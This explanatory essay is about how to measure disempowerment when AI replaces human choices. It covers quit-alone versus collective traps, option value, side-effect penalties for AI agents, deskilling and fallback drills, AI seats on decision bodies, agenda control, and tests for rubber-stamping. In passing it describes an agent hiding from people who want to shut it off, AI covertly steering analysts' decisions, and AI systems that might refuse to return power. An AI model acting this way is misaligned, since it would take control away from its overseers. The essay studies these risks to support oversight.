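Suppose using Instagram is worth −$5 to a student because it wastes time, and being off it while friends are on it is worth −$50. The student would need to be paid −5 − (−50) = $45 to quit alone, but would pay $5 for nobody to have it. Bursztyn and colleagues call this a product market trap. On average, TikTok users would need $55 to quit alone for four weeks and would pay $24 for nobody to have it during that time. By the same formula, being off TikTok while other students stay on it costs them an average of 55 + 24 = $79.

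The team repeated the experiment with map apps to test whether the students' answers reflected a dislike of technology companies or enjoyment of making others put down their phones. Students placed a large positive value on the existence of map apps, which counts against that explanation. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026), in *Product market traps in social media*, report that people who did not use TikTok were even keener to have it gone, with 83 per cent willing to pay something. Among users who wished the app gone, the most common reason for staying was fear of missing out.

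The exact figures are less certain. Only about half of the students who started the surveys agreed to take part in the deactivation study, and participants in the Instagram survey thought the mass deactivation had only about a 45 per cent chance of happening. The payments also suggested that TikTok was the worse trap, but when asked directly, 33 per cent of current users said they would prefer a world without TikTok and 57 per cent a world without Instagram.

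Whether an alternative is good enough can also depend on how many people move to it. In *Measuring Markets for Network Goods*, Bursztyn, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025) asked 900 young users in January 2025, when a US ban on TikTok seemed likely, how they would value other apps with and without it. If they alone had to give up TikTok, about as many would value Snapchat less as would value it more. If everyone had to give it up, the share who would value Snapchat more was 15 percentage points larger than the share who would value it less. An auditor who studied only people leaving alone would conclude that Snapchat was not a substitute.

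### What happens to people who quit

Deactivation experiments measure what leaving does to people, but nearly all of them study people who leave individually. *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) is the largest, with 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users. Some users could earn $150 by staying off Facebook or Instagram for the six weeks before the 2020 US election. A control group could earn $25 by staying off for the first week only.

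People who left Facebook for six weeks reported feeling better by 0.060 standard deviations on an index of happiness, depression and anxiety. The effect of leaving Instagram was 0.041, which was no longer statistically significant after the team adjusted for the number of outcomes tested. Both effects are small compared with the average of 0.27 in a review of psychological interventions. People spent most of the time they saved from Facebook, and all the time they saved from Instagram, on other phone apps.

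These results are compatible with a trap. Someone who quits alone avoids the feed but also misses what friends are doing, and the two effects may largely cancel out. If everyone quit, only the benefit of avoiding the feed would remain. Allcott and colleagues acknowledge that the effects could differ if many people left at once.

### Willingness to pay as a measure of harm

Bursztyn and colleagues' results show that the amount people must be paid to give up an app can badly overstate how much it benefits them. If that amount is $55, it is usually read as $55 of benefit, but it includes the penalty for leaving. Anything that makes life harder for non-users therefore looks like a gain for users. The researchers give the example of Apple's green message bubbles, which mark out people without iPhones and may sell iPhones by making it embarrassing not to have one.

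The £30 a month the patient would now pay for the assistant could include a penalty of this kind. As more patients use the assistant, clinics have more reason to stop answering the phone, which makes direct booking worse for everyone else and pushes more people to join. The same patient might also pay £10 for the whole town to go back to direct booking, which a survey only about their own subscription would miss. Asking both questions would be a clear improvement, though patients who had forgotten direct booking might offer nothing to bring it back.

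### When few people leave

The exit rate alone does not show whether people stay with a service because they like it or because they cannot easily leave. If only 2 per cent of patients stop using the assistant each year, the rest may like it.

An experiment can show whether users stay by choice or because leaving is difficult. Suppose a researcher randomly divides the assistant's users into three groups. The first keeps the current arrangement, the second is reminded that they can leave, and the third gets the same reminder with a button that sends their records to a clinic of their choice and arranges a call back. After three months, 1 per cent of the first group have left, 2 per cent of the second and 14 per cent of the third. About 12 per cent of users were therefore staying because leaving was difficult, and another 1 per cent because they had forgotten they could. If the third figure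 were 3 per cent instead, the developer could fairly say that most people stay by choice, at least given the clinics now available. The researcher should also check how many of those who left come back, since some people may leave because it is easy and then regret it.

Ordinary events sometimes provide a similar test. When a bank replaces a customer's payment card, subscriptions lapse unless the customer enters the new number. In *Selling Subscriptions* (2023), Liran Einav and colleagues found that cancellations jumped at these moments, because many subscribers had stayed only through inattention. They estimated that this inattention raised the revenue of the services they studied by between 14 and more than 200 per cent.

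A paid break can show whether people stay on a service out of habit. In an earlier experiment, published in 2020, Allcott and other researchers found that people who were paid to leave Facebook for four weeks used it less and valued it less afterwards. If they had stayed before because the service was good, most would presumably have gone back to using it as much as they used to.

If many people complain but few leave, that suggests they are stuck. If few people do either, a researcher can ask volunteers to try leaving and record where they fail.

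None of these tests can detect a collective trap, because each changes the situation of one person at a time. To detect one, researchers would have to help whole groups leave together. More than 800 University of Chicago undergraduates took part in a similar challenge to limit TikTok and Instagram to an hour a day for two weeks. For every 10 minutes they cut, they spent 8.6 more minutes on other social apps, according to *Measuring Markets for Network Goods*. The challenge had no control group, but it suggests that even people who leave together may move to a similar service. For the clinic assistant, a fairer trial would reopen direct booking at every clinic in one town, leave a similar town unchanged, and compare how many patients in each still used the assistant a year later.

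## Whether lost options can be recovered

A town can reopen direct booking only if its clinics can still take bookings themselves. Some may have kept a phone line and a receptionist who can manage appointments, while others have disconnected the line and let the receptionist go. The patient can reach 5 clinics today in either case, so counting options does not measure how long the loss will last.

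One remedy is to multiply the number of lost options by how long they are unavailable. If a patient can't use 7 clinics for 3 months, the loss is 21 clinic-months. If the patient never regains access, the loss over ten years is 840 clinic-months. But a permanent loss also prevents people from correcting the decision when they find out that it was a mistake, and this score doesn't measure that harm.

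### The value of keeping an option open

In 1974, Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* and Claude Henry's *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty* showed how to value the chance to correct a choice later. Both papers showed that someone who compares only average costs and benefits will make irreversible choices too readily, because that comparison leaves out the benefit of deciding later with better information.

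Suppose a clinic is deciding whether to close its phone line, which costs £40,000 a year. The line is worth £30,000 to patients this year. There is a 30 per cent chance that the clinic's AI assistant will prove unreliable, in which case the line will be worth £100,000 next year. Otherwise it will be worth nothing next year. The clinic will know by the end of this year whether the assistant is reliable.

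| Plan | This year | Next year, on average | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close the line for good | £0 | £0 | £0 |
| Keep it for both years whatever happens | −£10,000 | −£10,000 | −£20,000 |
| Keep it for a year, then decide | −£10,000 | 0.3 × £60,000 = £18,000 | £8,000 |
| Close it, and reopen for £25,000 if needed | £0 | 0.3 × £35,000 = £10,500 | £10,500 |

The line costs £10,000 more than its average benefit in each of the two years, so a clinic that looked only at averages would close it. But being able to decide next year whether to run it is worth £18,000, which more than covers this year's loss. If the clinic could reopen the line for £25,000, closing it now would be better still. Keeping it open is the better choice only if reopening would cost more than about £33,000, so the score for a lost option should depend on what it would cost to restore.

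The argument justifies keeping only some options. If the assistant had a 10 per cent chance of being unreliable, being able to decide later would be worth only £6,000, and the clinic should close the line. Waiting also has no value if nobody checks how the assistant performs. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), which applies the idea to companies adopting AI, notes that a later choice counts as a real option only if someone has a credible right to make it. Its model includes a pilot that lets a company learn at limited cost before it commits. A clinic could run a pilot by moving a few of its bookings to the assistant.

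### Scoring what an AI agent puts out of reach

AI safety researchers needed a similar score for machines. An AI agent told to cross a room quickly may break a vase on the way, because its instructions do not mention vases. Researchers call such unwanted changes side effects. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) subtract a penalty for side effects from the agent's reward. A valuable task can then outweigh a small loss, whereas a ban on irreversible actions would stop the agent from ever breaking eggs for an omelette.

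Their measure, relative reachability, starts with how easily the agent can get from state x to state y:

R(x; y) = the highest average of γᴺ that the agent can achieve

Here N is the number of steps and γ is a discount factor of at most 1. If the agent can never get to y, R is 0. The penalty is the average loss of reachability compared with a baseline state s′, such as the state that would exist if the agent had done nothing:

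d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) Σ max(R(s′; y) − R(s; y), 0)

The sum is over all states y, and |S| is the number of states. Some earlier methods tested only whether the agent could return to its starting state, so they penalised breaking one vase as heavily as breaking a hundred.

Attainable utility preservation, from Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, looks at goals instead of states. The designer gives the agent a list of extra goals. For each one, Qᵢ(s, a) is the most reward the agent could collect if it took action a in state s and then pursued that goal:

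Penalty(s, a) = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

The symbol ∅ means doing nothing. The agent's adjusted reward is

r(s, a) − λ × Penalty(s, a) / Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

where r is the reward for its task and a higher λ makes it more cautious. In small simulated worlds, as few as five randomly generated goals were enough to steer the agent away from side effects, probably because an action that ruins one goal tends to ruin many others.

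For example, a robot stands in a hall with four rooms. Rooms A, B and C are one step away. The door of room D is closed, so reaching it takes two steps. With γ = 0.9, reachability is 0.90 for A, B and C and 0.81 for D. The table uses the four rooms both as the states and as the extra goals.

| What the robot does | Effect | Relative reachability penalty | Attainable utility penalty, scaled |
|---|---|---|---|
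| Closes C's door | C falls from 0.90 to 0.81 | 0.023 | 0.026 |
| Jams C's door for good | C falls from 0.90 to 0 | 0.225 | 0.256 |
| Opens D's door | D rises from 0.81 to 0.90 | 0 | 0.026 |

Both measures penalise the permanent loss ten times as heavily as the temporary one. With γ = 1, relative reachability would give the closed door no penalty, because the robot can open it again.

Only attainable utility preservation penalises the gain in the last row. Turner and colleagues included gains in the penalty because an agent can increase what it can do by hiding from people who want to switch it off, and a penalty on losses alone would not discourage that.

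### From an agent's abilities to a person's options

Both formulas score what the agent can do. If a door jams, a robot strong enough to force it open loses almost no options, but a person in the same hall may be trapped. To score a person's options, an analyst must use the actions open to that person and allow for the person's mistakes, as goal-attainment power does. *Be Considerate* (2021) took the first step by rewarding an agent according to how many options other agents could still start after that agent had finished.

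The score should count only decreases, as relative reachability does, because gaining an option is not a loss. Relative reachability also doesn't let new family practices cancel out the loss of the heart clinic, as channel capacity or a simple count of options could.

The baseline, meaning the state the present is compared with, needs the most thought. When Krakovna and colleagues used the starting state, their agent tried to prevent changes it had not caused, such as a customer eating a dish in a simulated sushi restaurant. When they used the state the world would have reached if the agent had never acted, it took a vase off a conveyor belt to earn a reward, then put it back and let it break. Comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment avoided both problems.

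That baseline suits an agent choosing its next step, but it would measure a patient's losses poorly, because each month's baseline would leave out the clinics that closed the month before. Oberman uses a fixed reference point: what the person could have attained at the outset without the adviser, judged by the goals they had then. An analyst using this method must still account for clinics that would have closed anyway, for instance by observing a similar town without the assistant.

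Krakovna and colleagues also acknowledge that their measure values all states equally, considers how long it takes to reach a state but not what else reaching it requires, and takes too much computation to calculate exactly except in very simple worlds. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) extends attainable utility preservation by adjusting the strength of the penalty while the agent runs, to limit how often bad outcomes occur.

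*Can You Undo It?* (2026) takes a simpler approach for AI agents that use software. It sorts their actions into five classes by what someone could restore or compensate for, and its default settings ask for confirmation in three of them. It points out that undoing an action can also do damage, for example when restoring a file from a saved copy erases a colleague's later work.

### Skills that fade when AI does the work

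Software can restore a lost file, but a clinic can bring back its phone line only if people can still do the job. Several experiments suggest that people do worse at a task just after AI has helped them with it. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), 354 people worked on fraction problems, 191 with an AI assistant. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and set three more problems. Those who had used it did worse on these problems and were less persistent. But the others had practised more, and practice improves performance on fractions, so the experiment is better evidence that people learn less when AI does the work than that they lose existing skills.

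The effect depends on how people use AI. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) describes a study of high-school mathematics in which unrestricted AI help lowered students' later unaided scores, while a tutor that offered structured help largely avoided the harm. In *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), people who received feedback meant to make them reflect on their use of AI scored close to those who had worked without AI.

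The best-known evidence on experienced workers comes from colonoscopy, a bowel examination in which doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In late 2021, four Polish centres introduced an AI system that detects possible growths, which doctors then used in some examinations but not others. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the system was introduced with those in the three months after. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, according to Zhou (2025) in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*. The doctors found adenomas in 28.4 per cent of 795 examinations before the change and in 22.4 per cent of 648 after it. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the fall ran from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

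The study did not assign doctors to use AI at random, so something else may have caused the fall. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani notes that the total number of examinations nearly doubled, which may have left doctors tired or rushed. Osmani also doubts that doctors with 27 years' experience would lose a skill in three months. Zhou adds that the patients differed between the two periods and that the study did not report how long doctors spent looking.

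The same doctors' results with AI strengthen these doubts. They found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of examinations, according to The Hospitalist, which is also below the original 28.4 per cent. A change in patients or workload could have lowered both rates, but so could a loss of skill that the AI only partly made up for. Budzyń and two co-authors described their work as hypothesis-generating in a reply to letters about the study, including *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* by van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025).

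Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) tested what happens after doctors stop using AI altogether. Their Norwegian trial, reported in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. The table shows how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
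| 6 experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's rate after AI differed significantly from its rate before. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish doctors did worse because they were still using AI in their other examinations, and that the effect may disappear once doctors stop using AI. This is plausible, but the trial can't confirm it. The AI did not help the experienced doctors, so they may never have relied on it, and the margin of error allows for a fall of about 5 percentage points. The less experienced doctors were still learning, which could have hidden a loss.

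*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study. The evidence for lasting skill loss among experienced doctors is therefore weak. But even a temporary loss would matter in an outage, because doctors would have to work without AI immediately.

### Which lost skills matter

Not every lost skill disempowers people. Van de Sande and colleagues argue that doctors who leave part of a task to a reliable tool may be putting their attention to better use. They say this becomes unsafe only when institutions fail to preserve the abilities people need if the tool is missing or wrong. A patient who has forgotten how to book by phone can probably relearn it in one call, but a receptionist who can no longer tell which callers need urgent care may take months to recover that skill, and patients could be harmed in the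 meantime.

*AI as Teammate* (2026) calls restoring the lost practice the most straightforward remedy in principle, but practice can restore a skill only in people who once had it. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, warn that people who learn a job with AI may never develop the basic skills. A temporary loss could therefore become nearly permanent when the last trained receptionists retire.

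Returning to unaided work may be harder than adopting AI was, even while everyone can still relearn the skills. Lambiotte (2026), in *Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption*, models people who work either alone or with AI and tend to copy more successful peers. Their skills grow with practice and fade with AI use. If an expert's unaided work is worth 1, a population of experts adopts AI only when AI-assisted work is worth more than 1. With the model's default settings, a population that relies on AI returns to unaided work only when AI-assisted work is worth less than 0.32, because anyone who goes back starts as a beginner. A period of low AI prices could therefore leave people relying on AI long after prices have risen again.

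The threshold for returning rises to 0.49 if people relearn twice as fast, but it does not depend on how fast skills fade. Nobody in this model plans ahead or pays for retraining, so a real institution could return sooner. Even so, the model gives a good reason to measure how fast people relearn as well as how much they have forgotten.

### Testing whether people can take a task back

An organisation can't judge how well its staff would perform without AI from how well they perform with it. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, simulate organisations that use an automated checker alongside human reviewers. With the best checker, an organisation catches 99.3 per cent of errors while the checker works but only 21.5 per cent when it first fails, because the organisation has stopped paying for practice. With the weakest checker, the figures are 86.8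 and 75.0 per cent.

The most direct test is to have staff handle new cases without AI while a tester records the errors they catch, their false alarms and the time they take. False alarms matter because someone who flagged every case would catch every error. Repeating the test shows how quickly skill fades, and retesting after practice shows how quickly it returns. *Managing the Human Fallback* (2026) recommends holding some tasks back from AI to collect these figures.

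A fallback drill tests the whole organisation by switching the AI off and seeing whether the work continues. Some industries already require regular practice or testing. As Gan and Gan describe, US nuclear reactor operators must work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts every quarter to keep their active status, and must pass an operating test every year. Airline pilots must have made three take-offs and landings in the previous 90 days. Rules like these need records that show whether people comply. The US aviation regulator encouraged airlines to let pilots fly manually more often, but in 2016 its auditor found that the regulator was poorly placed to tell how often pilots did so.

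How much practice people need to keep their skills is uncertain. *The Institutional Window* (2026) presents a model in which radiologists would have to read more than nine in ten cases without decisive help from AI to keep theirs, which would give up most of AI's benefit. But the model assumes that people learn only when the AI fails. Gan and Gan allow for simulations and exercises, which could preserve skills while giving up much less of that benefit.

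Planning to retrain people after a failure is not enough, because too few skilled people may remain while replacements train. Suppose a town needs 10 receptionists who can recognise urgent calls, loses 10 per cent of those remaining each month, and takes four months to train replacements. If it starts with 10, it will have about 7 after three months. To still have at least 10 at that point, it must start with 10 / 0.9³ = 13.7, rounded up to 14.

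### Reopening the clinics

Ten of the 12 clinics no longer take direct bookings. An auditor could ask each of these ten to accept them for a day, with volunteers phoning in as patients, and then estimate what it would take to restore direct booking permanently. The results below are invented.

| Clinics | What remains | Calls handled correctly | Time to reopen | Cost for each clinic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
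| 4 | phone line and trained staff | 92% | 1 day | £500 |
| 3 | phone line, untrained staff | 55% | 3 weeks | £6,000 |
| 2 | neither | none | 5 months | £40,000 |
| 1, for heart care | a contract that bars direct booking | none | 3 years | nothing once the contract ends |

If the town decided today to bring back direct booking, patients could book 6 clinics directly tomorrow, 9 within three weeks, 11 after five months and all 12 after three years. The delays would add up to about 48 clinic-months without direct booking, 36 of them at the heart clinic. Patients who are happy with the assistant would have little reason to notice these delays before the assistant failed.

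A one-day drill may overstate how well the clinics would cope. They could hire temporary staff if they knew the date, and a receptionist who copes for a day might not cope for a month. The auditor should therefore hold the drill without warning and repeat it. The auditor should also test patients. If people who used to book by phone take 15 minutes on their first attempt but are back to their old 6 minutes by the third, they have lost very little.

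On the earlier figures, a clinic should keep its line if reopening it would cost more than about £33,000. Closing the line therefore made sense at the 7 clinics that could reopen it for £500 or £6,000, but was probably a mistake at the 2 that would need £40,000. A yearly drill would show whether the 4 best-prepared clinics were losing their trained staff, and would give the remaining staff some practice.

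## Who still decides in institutions

No patient alone can decide that the clinics should reopen direct booking. Suppose a health committee sets the rules for the town's clinics. If an AI system took over the committee's decisions tonight, every patient could still book the same 5 clinics tomorrow. No one's option set would shrink, but together the residents would have lost the power to change how their clinics work.

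Measuring each resident's influence over the committee would hardly help, because each has so little influence to lose. Suppose 10,001 residents choose between two slates of members, and each is equally likely to vote for either. The chance that one resident's vote decides the result is about 0.8 per cent. If elections stopped mattering, the residents as a group would lose full control of the committee, but each resident's influence would fall only from 0.8 per cent to zero.

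### Counting the groups that can decide

Moon and Boudreaux, of the American research organisation RAND, therefore measure the power of groups. Their model draws on social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups turn their members' preferences into decisions. Its basic unit is the decisive coalition, a group whose agreement is enough to settle a decision. A decisive coalition is minimal if it would stop being decisive without any one of its members. Moon and Boudreaux propose tracking how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are, and who belongs to them.

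Suppose the town's committee has five seats and decides by majority. Any three members can settle a matter, and there are 10 ways to pick three members from five, so the committee has 10 minimal coalitions. The table shows how these coalitions change as AI systems replace people.

| Seats held by AI | All-human coalitions | Mixed coalitions | All-AI coalitions | Fewest human votes needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
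| 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| 1 | 4 | 6 | 0 | 2 |
| 2 | 1 | 9 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 9 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 |

In a five-member body that decides by majority vote, replacing one person with an AI system removes 6 of the 10 possible three-person majorities, even though people still hold 80 per cent of the seats. With two AI systems, the three remaining people must all agree to outvote them, while a proposal both AI systems support needs only one human vote. With three AI systems, the two remaining people can't pass anything without an AI system's vote.

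These counts treat the seats as independent, but two seats held by the same AI model would probably vote alike. The six coalitions that contain only one of those seats would then rarely form. Three of the remaining four contain both. An analyst should therefore record which model holds each seat as well as how many seats AI holds.

Moon and Boudreaux call it "AI enfranchisement" when AI systems gain decision-making power and "human disenfranchisement" when fewer people have decision-making roles. If the committee handed its routine work to software and shrank from five people to three, it would have three minimal coalitions of two people each. Every coalition would still be all human, so an analyst who looked only at composition would see no change.

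The model also has an end state, in which a single minimal coalition is decisive for every choice. If that coalition has one member, the institution is a dictatorship. The coalition need not include any AI, since it could be three executives who jointly control everything. Taken literally, the description also fits a jury that must be unanimous, because its only decisive coalition is the whole jury. But every juror has a veto, so few people would call the jurors disempowered. Approaching the end state is alarming only if most of the people affected are outside the coalition.

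In the RAND interview *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux gives three reasons why people might be unable to reverse such a state: the AI systems would have to agree to give power back, people might no longer have the skills to use it, and removing AI from so many institutions would be costly and complex. These reasons are plausible, but counting coalitions does not measure any of them. Fallback tests provide better evidence about skills and costs.

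### An AI system on a board of directors

Samruk-Kazyna, Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund, has had an AI system called SKAI on its board since 26 September 2025. The fund's *First in the Region* (2025) describes SKAI as an independent member with voting rights, and *Your country’s sovereign wealth fund, decided by a machine?* (Marabai, 2025) reports that SKAI votes on strategic and financial decisions.

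According to Samruk-Kazyna's *Board of Directors and its Committees*, the board decides by simple majority, and SKAI took part in 6 of the board's 7 meetings in the rest of 2025. At the end of that year, the board consisted of seven people and SKAI. If all eight vote, a majority is five, and 21 of the 56 possible groups of five are all human. Without SKAI, any four of the seven people could have passed a decision. Unless the chairman can break a tie, SKAI can block a decision that exactly four people support, but it can't pass one that fewer than four support.

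SKAI's attendance does not show whether its vote has ever changed a decision. According to Samruk-Kazyna's *Annual Report 2025*, SKAI also analyses regulatory documents and the board's decisions since 2008 to help the directors make better-informed decisions. If all seven human directors consult it, this advice could influence them far more than its one vote in eight. People still have control above the board, because the government owns the fund, elects its board and could presumably replace SKAI.

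Official headcounts can hide a change like this. Kazakhstan's stock exchange, KASE, announced in *Composition of SWF Samruk-Kazyna's Board of Directors changed* (2026) that the board "consists of eight people", but one of the eight is SKAI. The human membership may have changed since then, as the fund got a new head on 1 December (Kemelova, 2026, *Zhenis Kassymbek Appointed Head of Samruk Kazyna*).

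### Choosing what reaches the vote

An AI system can also take choices away from a committee without holding a seat. Moon and Boudreaux call this "AI agenda control", and Boudreaux considers it the most subtle of their three mechanisms because people may never learn about the options AI excluded. Suppose residents send the town's committee 12 proposals for how clinics should take bookings, and an AI system forwards 3. Four of the five members might have voted for one of the other 9, but they never see it, even though the committee still has 10 minimal coalitions, all of them human.

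Whoever sets the agenda can sometimes determine the result without excluding anything. Suppose the committee is choosing between booking by phone, through a website or through the AI assistant. Two members prefer them in that order. Two prefer the website, then the assistant, then the phone. The last member prefers the assistant, then the phone, then the website. If the committee votes on two proposals and then puts the winner against the third, the result depends on which pair comes first:

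| First vote | Second vote | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Phone beats website, 3–2 | Assistant beats phone, 3–2 | Assistant |
| Website beats assistant, 4–1 | Phone beats website, 3–2 | Phone |
| Assistant beats phone, 3–2 | Website beats assistant, 4–1 | Website |

In the 1970s, Michael Levine and Charles Plott used an agenda to influence which aircraft their own flying club chose to buy. They designed it to favour the fleet they wanted, and the club chose that fleet.

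People who chair meetings or draft papers for ministers have always had some of this power. But colleagues can usually find out who drew up a shortlist and ask why, whereas an AI system's priorities may have been set when it was designed. Tech Policy Press' *Where Is Accountability When Governments Deploy AI* argues that this separates power from accountability, because residents complain to elected officials about what a system does, but its designers and the people who authorised it have already made the decisive choices.

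To detect agenda control, an auditor needs the list of proposals from before the AI system filtered it. The auditor could show the committee all 12 proposals for a trial period without revealing the system's shortlist. If the committee chose a proposal outside the shortlist in 30 per cent of decisions, the shortlist would have excluded its preferred choice in those decisions. The test is less useful if AI also writes the proposals, because then nobody has an unfiltered list. The auditor could then ask residents or staff to draft some proposals without AI and see whether the committee chooses any of them.

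### Adoption and labour's share of income

Coalition counts are rarely available, so people tracking disempowerment across a whole economy tend to use statistics that governments already collect. The simplest is the AI adoption rate. According to Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, 20 per cent of EU businesses with at least 10 employees used AI in 2025, up from 13.5 per cent in 2024.

Like other figures on AI use, this adoption rate does not separate useful help from lost control. A business that uses AI to transcribe meetings counts the same as one that lets AI decide whom to dismiss. As *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out, people routinely delegate decisions while keeping the ability to change the objectives, the rules and who has authority. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* suggests supplementing adoption figures with interviews of people who use AI in each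 sector. Statistical offices could also ask in their business surveys who can overrule the AI system and when they last did so.

Labour's share of income is the part of national income that goes to people for their work rather than to the owners of capital. If AI made workers easier to replace, they would probably lose pay relative to owners, along with some of their power to bargain or strike. The International Labour Organization estimated in 2024 that labour's share of global income had fallen by 1.6 percentage points over two decades. Much of that fall came before businesses used AI widely, so AI can't be the main cause.

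A fall in labour's share of income is a reasonable warning sign that workers have lost bargaining power, but even a fall caused by AI is weak evidence about who controls institutions. Imagine two companies that each pay £60 million of their £100 million income to workers. The first buys robots to move goods in its warehouses, and its wage bill drops to £40 million, but an elected works council still has to approve any change to shifts. The second keeps all its warehouse staff and lets an AI system set their shifts, targets and pay. Labour's share falls by a third in the first company and stays the same in the second, even though workers in the second have lost more control.

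### Detecting rubber-stamping

People can hold every seat and see every proposal but still approve whatever AI recommends. Boudreaux suggests watching how often people override AI recommendations, how much time they have to decide, and how wide the AI's authority is. The override rate is the easiest to collect, but a low rate could mean either that the AI is usually right or that nobody is checking.

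Planting errors can help distinguish between the two explanations. Suppose two offices each review 1,000 AI recommendations on who should get home care, and nobody overrides a correct one. An auditor also slips 40 wrong recommendations into each office's work and withdraws them before they affect anyone.

| | Office A | Office B |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine recommendations overridden | 9 | 9 |
| Override rate | 0.9% | 0.9% |
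| Planted errors caught, out of 40 | 36 (90%) | 6 (15%) |
| Estimated genuine errors | 9 / 0.90 = 10 | 9 / 0.15 = 60 |
| Estimated errors missed | 1 | 51 |

The offices have the same override rate, but Office B is close to rubber-stamping. The estimates in the last two rows are sound only if the planted errors are about as hard to spot as the genuine ones. The estimates are also rough, because they rest on 40 planted errors. Airports have used a similar method for years, with software that adds images of weapons to X-rays of real bags and records whether the screener notices.

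An auditor should repeat the test, because reviewers' skills can fade too. Tech Policy Press' *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* argues that this is especially likely when questioning the system seems more trouble than it is worth. The auditor should also track what happens to each planted error after someone spots it. If reviewers privately say they noticed 30 of the 40 planted errors but reported only 18, and managers reversed only 9, more training in spotting errors would not fix the main problem.

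Planted errors work only where there is a right answer, but many institutional decisions are matters of judgment. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, a trial that Anthropic published in October 2026, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin used a method that does not need a right answer. They asked 50 professional analysts to use an AI agent to study data from an invented farming cooperative, which had to decide whether to offer an advice service to all its farms or end it. For each of four analytical decisions, a coin flip determined which of two defensible options the agent would favour, and the analysts did not know this.

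The analysts chose the agent's option 86 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected if they had ignored the agent. They were therefore 72 percentage points more likely to choose an option when the coin toss had made it the agent's (86 per cent against 14 per cent).

The agent also favoured one of the two final recommendations, chosen at random. This raised that recommendation's chances by 17 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. But in an exploratory analysis, the agent's leanings on the four earlier decisions alone predicted 82 per cent of the final recommendations, compared with 61 per cent for always guessing the more common one. The agent seems to have influenced the outcome mainly through choices of method, which a board reading the final report would be unlikely to question.

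Asking the analysts would not have revealed much of this. More than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When they justified their choices, 77 per cent repeated the agent's arguments, but only 15 per cent mentioned the agent.

The experts may have had good reason to trust the agent. 凤凰网's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese news report on the trial, says that 55 per cent of analyses done without AI had serious flaws in their methods or code, compared with 6 per cent of those done with it. Experts who followed the agent were therefore not necessarily approving bad work. But the agent's skill can't justify its leanings, which were set by a coin toss. Outside an experiment, those leanings would come from the model, and if many institutions used the same model, their experts might agree with one another without having reached their views independently.

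The researchers suggest that agents present the best case for both options or ask for the user's view first. Boudreaux similarly writes down ideas before consulting an AI model, for fear of accepting whatever it offers. An institution could also repeat the coin-flip test with its own staff, using decisions where either option would be acceptable.

### Minimum levels of human participation

Moon and Boudreaux recommend that researchers develop tests of how AI systems affect human decision-making, and that organisations track who belongs to their decisive coalitions over time and check whether they could restore human decision-making if necessary. RAND is developing "agency audits" that governments and companies could use when a new model comes out. A fixed schedule would help, because checks for slow changes are easy to put off. Sahoo (2026) argues in *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual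 disempowerment in post-AGI governance* that institutions' habit of putting visible crises ahead of hidden structural risks is itself a cause of disempowerment.

Moon and Boudreaux also want policymakers to consider minimum levels of human presence in decisive coalitions for high-stakes areas such as democratic government, military operations and critical infrastructure. On the five-seat committee, requiring at least one person in every minimal coalition would allow two AI seats, while requiring a human majority in each would allow only one.

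Either rule could fail if some of the people follow the AI. Suppose AI systems hold two of the five seats and always agree, and one of the three people approves whatever they recommend. The committee meets the weaker rule, but the AI systems' recommendations always get at least three votes, as they would if AI systems held three seats. A regulator could guard against this by counting a seat as human only if the person in it regularly catches planted errors.

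## How the capability approach measures real freedom

A committee seat gives little power to someone who can't judge the proposals. This difference between having something and being able to use it is central to the capability approach, a theory of welfare that Amartya Sen introduced in *Equality of What?* (1980).

Sen's best-known example compares a person who is fasting with one who is starving. Neither eats, so a record of their meals would not tell them apart, but only the person who is fasting could eat. Sen calls something a person is or does, such as being well fed, a functioning, and something the person has the real freedom to be or do a capability. The two people have the same functioning but different capabilities. Likewise, one patient may book through an AI assistant because it is convenient and another because no suitable clinic answers the phone, yet both would look the same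 in usage figures.

### What people can do with what they have

Having a resource doesn't always mean being able to use it. London and Heidari (2023), in *Beneficent Intelligence*, give the example of an older woman who wants to read library books. They write what she achieves as

b = f(x; s, c)

Here x stands for her resources, such as the library's collection and her bus fare. Her characteristics, c, include her eyesight, her strength and her ability to read English. Social conditions, s, include whether a library is nearby and whether social norms let her visit it. The function f is the way she chooses to use what she has. Her freedom is the set of all results she could reach by choosing among the resources and uses open to her.

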